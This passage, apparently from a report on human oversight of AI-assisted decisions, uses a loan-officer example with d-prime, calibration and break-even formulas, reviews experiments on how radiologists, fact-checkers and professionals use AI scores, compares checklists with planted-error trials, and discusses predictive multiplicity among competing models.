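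The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* ("d-prime"). Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that she overrides and *f* the share of right outputs that she overrides, her false-alarm rate. Then:

***d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*f*)**

The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. The formula assumes that suspicion follows two normal curves of equal width, which is a simplification.

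The officer in the earlier example caught 40% of wrong recommendations and overrode 20% of right ones, which gives a *d′* of about 0.59. When the bank told her to be more critical, the figures rose to 50% and 30%, and *d′* was about 0.52. The instruction lowered her threshold for overriding but did not improve her sensitivity. A general warning about automation bias would probably have the same effect.

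Other measures raise the threshold. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report after each override may leave an output alone because she couldn't explain her doubts well. Having to file the report might also make her read more carefully, which would raise her sensitivity too. The bank can't tell from a count of overrides which of these effects has occurred.

### When errors are rare

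The threshold matters most when the system is usually right. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs and 20 are wrong, so that it is 98.0% accurate on its own. An overseer catches 70% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overrides 10% of the right ones. Her *d′* is about 1.81, three times that of the loan officer above.

She fixes 14 of the 20 errors (70%) but wrongly overrides 98 of the 980 correct decisions (10%), so only one in eight of her overrides is correct. With the 6 errors she missed, 104 of the final decisions are wrong, and accuracy falls from 98.0% to 89.6%.

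She breaks even when the errors she adds equal the errors she fixes. If she still catches 70%, that happens when 980 × *f* = 14, so *f* is about 1.4%. For an AI with accuracy *a*, the general rule is:

**break-even *f* = *H* × (1 − *a*) / *a***

Even an overseer who caught all 20 errors would have to keep her false-alarm rate to about 2%.

She can't reach 1.4% just by raising her threshold, because that also makes her miss more errors. The table shows the effect of raising it if her sensitivity stayed at 1.81.

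| Threshold | Errors caught (of 20) | Right outputs overridden (of 980) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present threshold | 14 | 98 | 89.6% |
| Raised until the false-alarm rate is 1.4% | 7 | 14 | 97.3% |
| Raised until gains and losses are equal | 4 | 4 | 98.0% |
| Best possible | 2 | 1 | 98.1% |

At best, this overseer raises the AI's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, by overriding about three outputs in a thousand. An auditor would have trouble distinguishing her from someone who approves every output without reading it. To catch 70% of errors without lowering the AI's accuracy, she would need a *d′* of about 2.7, roughly 1.5 times her current level.

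She adds 98 errors for every 14 she catches. Like the loan officer, she can still reduce total harm if the errors she catches are, on average, more than seven times as harmful as the ones she adds. That is plausible when the AI misses a brain haemorrhage and a false alarm means one more look at the scan. It is harder to argue for loans, where one wrong refusal does about as much harm as another.

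Sterz and colleagues mention a different remedy, preselecting the outputs that people review. Suppose a cue picks out 100 of the 1,000 outputs, and 15 of the 20 errors are among them. If the overseer reviews only those, with the same 70% and 10% rates as before, she fixes 10.5 errors on average and adds 8.5. Accuracy rises slightly, from 98% to 98.2%. She does less damage because she doesn't review the other 900 outputs, almost all of which are right. However, her rates might be worse on the selected cases if they are harder, and a cue that picked out fewer errors could easily eliminate the gain.

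### What people do when they oversee

Experiments show that real overseers often have this problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after input from the AI, so most resemble the loan officer's arrangement.

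The results are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For decisions between fixed options, which include most of what the AI Act calls high-risk, the second difference was −0.27.

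The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments kept the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, better than either achieved separately.

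Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI, so expertise gives them sensitivity in the sense used above. This is a hypothesis, since the tasks also differed in other ways. If it is right, it is a problem for oversight, because organisations tend to adopt an AI for tasks where it outperforms their staff, and staff seem least able to correct it on those tasks. The results also varied a great deal between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

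Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built an automated review of experiments with generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow that second comparison. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents could have affected the figures. The review excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is still the closer match for a bank's credit score.

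#### Monitors who correct the smallest errors most

An average loss doesn't show which outputs people failed to correct. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied this directly by asking 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American high-school students had done in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources were equally accurate, typically off by 15 to 20 percentile ranks. One group had to accept the prediction and the other could change it. Everyone earned more for accurate answers.

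The people who could change the predictions did so in 63% of cases, so they weren't simply accepting them. But their final answers were slightly worse, off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that had to accept the predictions. They adjusted predictions that were off by at least 26 percentiles less often than those with smaller errors (60% compared with 64%), and by smaller amounts (9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3).

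The likely reason is that the monitors had no information that the model lacked. A student from a poor family who dislikes maths but gets a brilliant score will mislead any person or model that sees only the student's profile. The least accurate predictions therefore may not have looked suspicious. Sele and Chugunova note that experts might have done better, though they also suspect that experts would have relied less on the recommendations and lost accuracy as a result. The differences are small, and participants got no feedback during the task. Still, the study shows that frequent intervention is poor evidence of good oversight. It also suggests that the loan officer needs information the model hasn't seen, such as what comes up in a conversation with the applicant.

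#### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues give the full account of the experiment with HR and banking staff that the EU Policy Lab summarised, which tested oversight of unfairness, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people from Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which players could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict who would work or repay well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality.

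Then 1,411 professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Yet the generic AI still changed whom they picked. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI this tendency disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also put Italians at a disadvantage, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

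So people can override an AI often and still pass on its bias, because their overrides have little to do with the bias. The warning gave participants relevant knowledge, but they were paid for choosing productive applicants, not for fairness. Interviews with 13 of them showed that they saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, their intentions suited a recruiter or lender better than an overseer.

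### Time, training and motivation

Some of an overseer's limitations come from how her employer organises the work. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight and relate each to the four conditions. Time pressure reduces epistemic access, since a person with only seconds to respond to a warning can't investigate it. In extreme cases it also removes causal power, because the chance to override passes before she can act. Exhaustion weakens self-control, knowledge and intentions. Sterz and colleagues based the list on reasoning and earlier psychological research, and they don't estimate how large each effect is.

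After months without a visible mistake by the AI, an officer may become careless. Training can counteract this by showing people the system's errors before they start the job. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which such practice helped people find errors later. If the system is right 98% of the time, an officer who saw errors only on the job would encounter about one per fifty files, and without feedback she wouldn't know which file it was in.

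An overseer also has to stay interested. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology. The participants checked an AI's grading of student tests and had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for points the AI had wrongly awarded, using what they knew of its weaknesses, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They wanted to know exactly what their task was and how the AI had reached its grades, to contribute something that mattered, and to discuss cases with colleagues.

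The workshops explored what people want from oversight work but did not compare how many errors the different approaches caught. Checking only borderline grades, for instance, would miss a nonsensical answer that the AI had confidently given full marks. But boredom can also do harm. Sterz and colleagues warn that people in a badly designed job may override outputs just to feel needed, and a manager who saw those overrides in the records might mistake them for diligence.

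### Checklists and planted errors

The bank can't infer good oversight from the number of overrides, so it has to test how well its overseers work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor can work through a checklist of items such as whether the overseer has been trained, whether she has been told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and override them correctly.

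A checklist takes little effort and can establish that a measure exists. It works best for causal power, since an auditor can press the stop button and see whether the system stops. It is much weaker evidence of knowledge, because an officer with a certificate for attending a course may still not recognise a wrong refusal. Langer and colleagues also worry that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible.

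In a trial with planted errors, testers give the officer files whose right answers they know and insert some wrong recommendations. They record how many of these she catches and how many right recommendations she overrides, then compare her final decisions with how the AI would have done alone. Unlike a checklist, this can show whether she improves decisions under the conditions of the trial. The "forced error" in the Spanish supervisor's guide is a related idea, but a surprise error used to keep people alert measures their performance only if someone counts the results.

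Such a trial must include many correct recommendations, which a tester interested only in missed errors could easily leave out. If the officer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. To show with 95% confidence that her false-alarm rate is below the 1.4% in the example above, she would have to review about 210 correct recommendations without overriding any.

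The mix of test files also matters. If a fifth of them contain errors and she realises it, she has good reason to lower her threshold for flagging a file, and she will catch more errors than in a normal week. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A misplaced decimal point in someone's income is easy to insert and easy to find, but the errors in Sele and Chugunova's experiment came from people who didn't fit their profiles. Refusals are a further difficulty, because banks never learn whether the people they turned away would have repaid.

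When individual decisions have no right answer, testers can compare outcomes across groups of applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues gave some professionals a discriminatory AI and checked whether women and Italians fared worse. Such a trial can show that oversight fails to remove a bias, but not which individual decisions were wrong.

Trials are expensive, require people who know how to run experiments, and may not transfer from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by running a trial where a checklist gives no clear result. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine goes further and argues that the AI Act should make tests of oversight mandatory. It accepts that oversight sometimes works, citing British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. But in the writers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard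 poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. If that is typical, a bank can't assume that an officer who has used a model for a year has learned where it fails. The bank would also have to decide how long a test result remains valid, since a new version of the model may make mistakes the officer hasn't learned to catch.

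## How overseers use a single score

A trial with planted errors can show how many mistakes an overseer catches, but not why she misses the others. Part of the reason is how she uses the score. A loan officer, for example, sees a 60% risk of default, forms her own opinion from the file, and has to combine the two to approve or refuse the loan.

### What a calibrated score offers

A score is calibrated if events given a score of 60% happen about 60% of the time. If the bank's model is calibrated, about 60 of every 100 applicants with this score would default. A recommendation to refuse, shown without the score, looks the same at a risk of 51% as at 99%. A calibrated score lets the officer work out how often she would be wrong if she followed the recommendation, which is about 40 times in 100 at a score of 60% and about once in 100 at 99%.

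She can also weigh the probability against the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a default costs the bank €8,000, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs it €2,000 in lost interest. At a 60% risk, granting the loan costs 0.6 × €8,000 = €4,800 on average, while refusing costs 0.4 × €2,000 = €800, so she should refuse. The general rule is:

**refuse if the risk is above *C*ᵣ / (*C*ᵣ + *C*ᵈ)**

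*C*ᵣ is the cost of a wrong refusal and *C*ᵈ is the cost of a default. With these figures the threshold is 2,000/10,000, or 20%. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule to describe how a radiologist decides whether to recommend treatment, replacing the two euro amounts with the harm from a missed disease and the harm from a false alarm.

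The threshold depends on which losses the bank counts, not on the score. So far the bank has counted only its own money. If it also counted the harm to a wrongly refused applicant, and put the total loss from a wrong refusal at €8,000, the threshold would rise to 50%. The second model in the earlier example put the same applicant's risk at 40%. With a threshold of 20%, both models lead to a refusal and the officer could ignore the difference between them, but with a threshold of 50% they lead to opposite decisions.

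A model that gave every applicant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Calibration is also easy to achieve where outcomes are known. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) took an AI's raw scores for tens of thousands of factual statements, sorted them into 200 groups, and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. A bank could do this only for applicants it had lent to, because it can't observe whether the others would have repaid.

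### Combining the score with her own view

An ideal overseer would combine the score with everything else she knows. How much the score should change her judgment depends on how much of her own information the model already has.

Suppose 20% of applicants default on average. The officer reads a file before looking at the score and puts the risk at 40%. Then she sees the model's 60%. The risk is probably higher than 50%, the average of the two estimates. If everything she noticed was already in the model's data, her opinion adds nothing and the risk is 60%. If her opinion rests on separate evidence, such as an interview, then her evidence and the model's data are separate reasons to think this applicant riskier than average, and the risk is higher than either estimate.

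Odds make the calculation simple. An average risk of 20% is odds of 0.25 (one default for every four repayments). The model's 60% is odds of 1.5, six times the average, and the officer's 40% is odds of 0.67, about 2.67 times the average. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she can multiply the average odds by both factors: 0.25 × 6 × 2.67 = 4, which is a risk of 80%.

The same reasoning applies when she and the model disagree. Suppose she puts the risk at 10% and the model still gives 60%. If her evidence is entirely separate from the model's, the combined risk is 40%. If the model has already taken her evidence into account, the risk is still 60%. With a threshold of 50%, she should override the refusal in the first case and accept it in the second. So when she disagrees with a score, she needs to work out which of her evidence the model hasn't used. She often can't, because a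 bare score doesn't show which facts went into it.

### Radiologists who double-counted

Agarwal, Moehring and their co-authors studied how professionals combine a score with their own view. They had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and the others came from a healthcare system in Vietnam. For each possible disease, the radiologists gave a probability that the patient had it and, where relevant, recommended whether to treat or follow up.

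The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The AI was trained on more than 200,000 X-rays but no clinical histories, so radiologists who had the history had information the AI lacked. Before starting, they all studied fifty example cases with the AI's output and had to answer questions about how the AI worked. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average judgment of five experienced specialists as the right answer.

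The AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists. Those who saw its predictions moved their own probabilities towards the AI's, closing 18% of the usual gap. But on average they got no closer to the right answer. Without help, their probabilities were off by 0.227 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI changed this by 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the error by about 5%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer per case with the AI.

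The gains and losses behind this average roughly cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident, and worse when it gave a middling probability. Those who were unsure without the AI did better with it, while those who were almost certain that a disease was absent did worse. This last group is most like a loan officer who has good reason to approve an application and then sees a high risk score.

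Agarwal and colleagues point out that extra information can't harm someone who uses it correctly, since she could always disregard it. They therefore estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI's evidence and to their own. An ideal reader would give both a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 1.10 and the AI's only 0.29. Setting aside a constant in the model, a prediction that should have multiplied the odds of disease by six would have multiplied them by about 1.7. (These figures come from the June 2023 manuscript. The later fact-checking paper, which shares two of the authors, quotes 0.87 and 0.26 for the same study, which doesn't change the picture much.)

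Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why some answers got worse. Someone who makes only that mistake adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so any change to her decision is correct. The radiologists also behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of theirs, although both had looked at the same X-ray. A faint shadow could therefore count twice, once when the radiologist noticed it and once through the AI's probability. A person can make both mistakes at once, and telling her to trust the AI more would make the double-counting worse.

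The specialists whose judgments were used as the right answers could have been wrong about some patients, but the results were similar when the researchers defined the right answer in other ways. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the results.

### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in a paper revised in August 2026, involved amateurs and a simpler task. In its first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements were true or false. The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. With each statement, participants saw a calibrated probability that it was true from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in mid-2024. They could search the web, earned more for accurate answers, and learned the right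 answer after every statement.

People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but they and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's score was 50%, and it could do no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. When the score was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the score.

They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement scored 100% than on one scored 50%. This seems odd given their reluctance to follow the score, because if they trusted the AI enough to check less, they also had reason to accept its answer.

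Overconfidence probably explains much of it. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. These error rates were higher among participants who hadn't looked anything up. Many of them seem to have formed a quick impression and trusted it over the score.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to measure this with the same kind of weights as in the radiology study. The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8, fairly close to the ideal, but gave their own evidence 1.6. In a fuller model, removing this overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight on the AI's would have added only 0.1. The reduced effort did little damage. It mattered mainly for statements that the AI confidently rated false, where it made a person's own evidence 2.7 percentage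 points less likely to point to the right answer. The researchers hadn't preregistered this part of the analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

Radiologists and amateur fact-checkers both relied too little on a score, but apparently for different reasons. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overrate themselves. If that is right, a bank would need to know which description fits its officers before designing their training. An overconfident officer would gain little from seeing how accurate the model is, and might learn more from a record of her own mistakes.

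### Which cases to leave to people

Since people did better when the AI was uncertain and the AI did better when it was confident, the researchers considered dividing the work. Their best policy lets the AI decide alone when its score is below 33% or above 69%, and gives the rest to a person who can see the score. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried this policy and four others.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
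|---|---|
| People decide every case, without a score | 68.9% |
| People decide every case, with the exact score | 72.3% |
| People decide every case, with one of three possible scores | 72.5% |
| The AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the others without a score | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the others with the score | 74.9% |

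Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either one. But once the researchers had divided them, showing people the score added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A score near 50% contains little information, so people lose little by not seeing it. Nearly all the benefit of the AI's confidence came from using it to decide which cases a person should look at. A statistical model that combined people's answers with the AI's scores as well as possible reached only 75.3%, so helping people use the score better could not have added much.

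The radiology study similarly recommends sending most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help, unless someone can correct the mistakes radiologists make in using it.

It isn't obvious that a bank could or should do the same. If its model refused everyone above a certain risk, those refusals would be solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The division also maximises accuracy and treats all mistakes alike. Among cases with a calibrated score of 90%, one in ten is an error, and no person would review it under this policy. The experiment suggests that a reviewer with no special information wouldn't find many of those errors, or would add more than she removed. An officer might do better if she could telephone the applicant, or if she reviewed only the cases in which someone complains.

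If people must make every decision, the same results support showing them the score. Doing so raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, though the AI alone would still have been slightly more accurate.

This last comparison gets worse for people as the AI improves. The researchers used their estimates of how people respond to each score to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model alone classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. If people saw its scores and made every decision themselves, their predicted accuracy was 83.0%. The best policy still assigned people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but its predicted accuracy was only about 0.4 percentage points higher than the AI's alone. The prediction assumes that people would treat a score of 90% the same way from either model, which they might not do if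 they had heard that the new one was better. Also, some of the new model's apparent errors were due to mistakes or ambiguities in the database.

### When calibration isn't enough

A calibrated score can still mislead an overseer if it fits badly with her own sense of a case. Suppose a model gives each of 200 loan applicants a 60% chance of default, and 120 of them would default, so the score is calibrated. The loan officer feels uneasy about 100 of them, of whom 50 would default. Of the 100 she feels good about, 70 would default. If she overrides the model to approve the applicants she feels good about, she will approve the riskier group.

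Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, call this a lack of alignment between the AI's confidence and the person's. The two are aligned if, whenever the AI and the person are each at least as confident of an outcome in one set of cases as in another, the outcome is at least as frequent in the first set. They measure misalignment by the largest violation of this rule. In the loan example it is 0.2, because defaults fall from 70% to 50% as the officer becomes more worried and the score stays the same. In earlier theoretical work, they showed that misalignment limits how well even a rational person can do if she trusts a prediction more when its stated confidence is higher.

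They tested the idea with a card game played by 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black, and stated how confident she was. Then she saw an AI's probability that the card was red, and could change her answer. For every probability the AI gave, one pile had more red cards than that probability implied and one had fewer. These differences averaged out, so the AI was perfectly calibrated.

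The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, people saw too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's score implied, and too many when it had less. Among piles with the same AI score, the redder ones therefore looked less red to them. One comparison group saw an unbiased sample, and another saw a sample biased in the opposite, helpful direction.

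When people's initial guess was wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group. The AI was equally well calibrated in every group, so calibration can't account for the difference. It may be partly because the AI and the participant disagreed less often in the poorly aligned group, which gave the AI fewer chances to correct a mistake, as when two models share their errors.

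A fourth group played with the same misleading cards, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities so that they were calibrated separately for people with different levels of confidence. This cut the measure of misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12. The effect on decisions was small, about two percentage points, and the evidence for it was strong only where people's first guesses were correct.

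A card game rigged by the researchers shows that misalignment can do harm, but not how common it is among loan officers. A bank could find out by asking officers to record their own estimates before they see the score, then comparing them with what happened to the loans. Few banks are likely to have such records, and officers may not welcome the extra step.

### Fewer levels

If people misuse precise probabilities, a bank might show something simpler, such as a red, yellow or green light. The fact-checking experiment included a version of this, in which participants saw one of only three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%), each the average for a range of scores. This simplification did not measurably reduce their accuracy, which was 72.5%, against 72.3% with the exact score.

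Merging scores can do harm if it mixes cases that people would handle differently. By the first-stage estimates, people were right about 73% of the time at a score of 24% and 79% of the time at a score of 81%. If a display combined equal numbers of these cases into one category, the average score would be about 52%, where people were right only 62 to 64% of the time. The three lights worked because people's accuracy changed steadily within the range each light covered, so little was lost by averaging the scores.

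An experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) gave stronger support for coarse signals. According to Agarwal and colleagues, people made better decisions when they saw a simple recommendation of one option or the other than when they saw the full score. But the AI already had all the information these people had, so it would have done better still without them. In that situation, a simple recommendation helps because it gets people to follow the AI more.

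The fact-checking data support this reading. The researchers found that a recommendation with two values would make people most likely to agree with the AI, while the full score would make their answers most accurate. An overseer who is supposed to bring her own information to a case therefore probably needs more than a recommendation, though perhaps not much more than three levels.

### Scores in courts and admissions offices

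People in experiments know that someone is studying how they use a score. In ordinary work, the score is one item among many, and its effect varies a good deal. Lee and colleagues review several field studies. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. The judges were still lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and they used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial, Imai and colleagues found that giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions.

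The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues tested a narrower question, whether it matters which of two defensible scores an official sees. They call the size of this effect "algorithmic sensitivity". As described earlier, they randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models' scores to show for each applicant, and showing the more favourable score made almost no difference. This design let them study the question without giving anyone a score from a model they knew to be worse.

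If officers responded strongly to the scores, the effect should grow with the gap between the two scores. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of admission changed when officers saw the higher score.

| Gap between the scores | Model 1 gave the higher score | Model 2 gave the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 2 deciles | −1.1 | +1.4 |
| 3 deciles | −3.7 | +1.0 |
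| 4 deciles | +2.8 | +3.7 |
| 5 deciles | +3.8 | −4.7 |

Three of these figures (−3.7, +3.7 and −4.7) are statistically significant when tested individually, but they differ in sign, and the groups with large gaps are small. With this many comparisons, the gaps look more like noise than a pattern.

Most disagreements fell in the middle of the scale, where the university rarely admits applicants, so the researchers looked separately at the 3,561 applicants for whom the models disagreed and at least one model gave a 9 or a 10. The average effect for this group was also close to zero (−0.5 points). They also found no clear effect for women, first-generation students or under-represented minorities.

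The university had asked officers to use the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early or closer attention. It set no cut-off, and the score alone couldn't decide an application. Officers also read recommendation letters, which neither model had seen. These conditions may have weakened the score's influence, though the experiment didn't vary any of them. A bank gives its officer a much stronger push to follow the score if its software recommends a refusal at 60%.

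The officers never saw that the models disagreed, so the experiment leaves open what they would have done had they known.

The result also isn't evidence of good oversight, since the officers may have ignored the scores. Lee and colleagues say their results don't establish that reviewers did the kind of checking that oversight policies assume. They do regard the scores as meaningful inputs, partly because applicants with higher displayed scores were more likely to be admitted. But the models were built to predict admission, so their scores would have correlated with the decisions even if no officer had looked at them.

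Whether insensitivity to a score is good depends on what the score predicts. The admissions scores predicted how the office would have treated an applicant in the past, and an officer may reasonably think her own judgment should replace that. But if a calibrated model gives one loan applicant a 10% risk of default and another 60%, an officer who treats both alike without knowing anything the model lacks is ignoring information that would have improved her decisions. She avoids over-reliance only because she under-relies on every score.

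### Overrides that help and overrides that harm

Studies of child-welfare screening come closer to testing whether officials can tell good scores from bad ones. Screeners see a risk score beside each report of possible neglect or abuse and decide which reports to investigate. Lee and colleagues report that De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. The screeners could therefore recognize some of the wrong scores, presumably because they had other information from the report or their own records.

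Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. The screeners therefore weren't just reproducing the algorithm's pattern, though the smaller gap doesn't prove that their individual decisions were more accurate.

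In Kentucky, discretion had the opposite effect and made racial disparities in detention worse. A bail reform there gave judges a recommended default based on risk scores, which they could override. Albright (2019) found that they overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Like the recruiters and bankers in the EU experiment, the judges brought their own preferences to the decision.

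The screeners and the judges both used their power to override, and the difference lay in which cases they chose.

A score may change how much weight an overseer gives to risk, even if she reads the risk correctly. In laboratory experiments by Green and Chen (2021), which Lee and colleagues also summarise, algorithmic risk assessments altered how people weighed risk against other considerations. This could undermine a policy's aims even when people's predictions became more accurate. In the loan example, the score should affect only the officer's estimate of the risk, and the threshold should depend on how harmful each of the two mistakes would be. But a large "60%" on the screen may draw her attention to the danger of default and away from what a refusal does to the applicant, so that she acts as if the threshold had fallen from 50% to 40%. She would then refuse people whom the bank's policy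 would accept, and someone checking her risk estimates would find nothing wrong.

A bank could guard against this by fixing the threshold in its lending policy and asking the officer to judge only the risk. It would then have to put a figure on the harm to a wrongly refused applicant, which it can avoid as long as the officer weighs that harm in each case.

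## What disagreement between models says about a case

Suppose the bank now asks several models about each applicant and shows the loan officer all the answers. A panel is a group of models like this, or several runs of one model. If the verdicts differ, the result is a split. What an ideal reader could learn from a split depends on why the models disagree and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

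### How much equally good models disagree

Marx, Calmon and Ustun measure predictive multiplicity in two ways. Both compare the most accurate model available with all "competing" models, whose error rates are at most slightly higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the user switched to a single competing model. In their example of four rules that each got 75 of 100 cases right, discrepancy is 50%, because any two rules disagree on 50 cases. Ambiguity is 100%, because at least two of the rules disagree on every case.

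Marx and colleagues applied both measures to COMPAS, an American dataset for predicting whether defendants will be rearrested. Their best simple linear model was wrong about a third of the time. Among linear models within one percentage point of its error rate, discrepancy was 17%, so a court that swapped one such model for another could change the prediction for about one defendant in six. Ambiguity, the share of defendants for whom some near-equal model predicted the opposite, was 44%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

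These are worst cases over every competing model, and no real panel includes every such model. When the researchers fitted 1,100 models to the COMPAS data with a standard method, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. So when a panel agrees about someone, that doesn't prove every good model would give the same prediction.

The more accurate two models are, the less often they can disagree. On a yes-or-no question, they can differ only when one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong a third of the time could disagree on up to two-thirds of cases, but two that are each wrong 2% of the time can disagree on at most 4%.

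A bank's models can agree on yes-or-no predictions and still give conflicting risk scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) defines a person's viable prediction range as the lowest and highest risk that any competing model gives her. In the paper's illustration, two models of similar quality make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one gives one person a risk of 9.3% and the other gives her 40.0%. If these were risks of default, a bank with a 20% threshold would grant the loan on the first score and refuse it on the second.

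They then counted a score as conflicting if a competing model changed it by at least 20 percentage points. By that standard, ambiguity was 35.3% in the breast cancer data, 51.4% in the arrest data and 95.8% in the apnoea data. Discrepancy was much lower, at 3.6%, 5.4% and 1.2%. Nearly every apnoea patient could have received a very different score from some competing model, yet no single competing model would have changed more than 1.2% of the scores that much. An officer who sees the scores of two or three models may therefore see far less disagreement than the ambiguity figures suggest. She would probably see most of it near the middle of the scale, since people with scores close to 50% had high ambiguity in all seven datasets.

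### What an average hides

The simplest way to turn several scores into one is to average them. Suppose three models all give one applicant a 0.60 risk of default, but give another applicant 0.95, 0.60 and 0.25. Both averages are 0.60, so the officer would see the same number for each.

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, makes the difference precise. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, it is:

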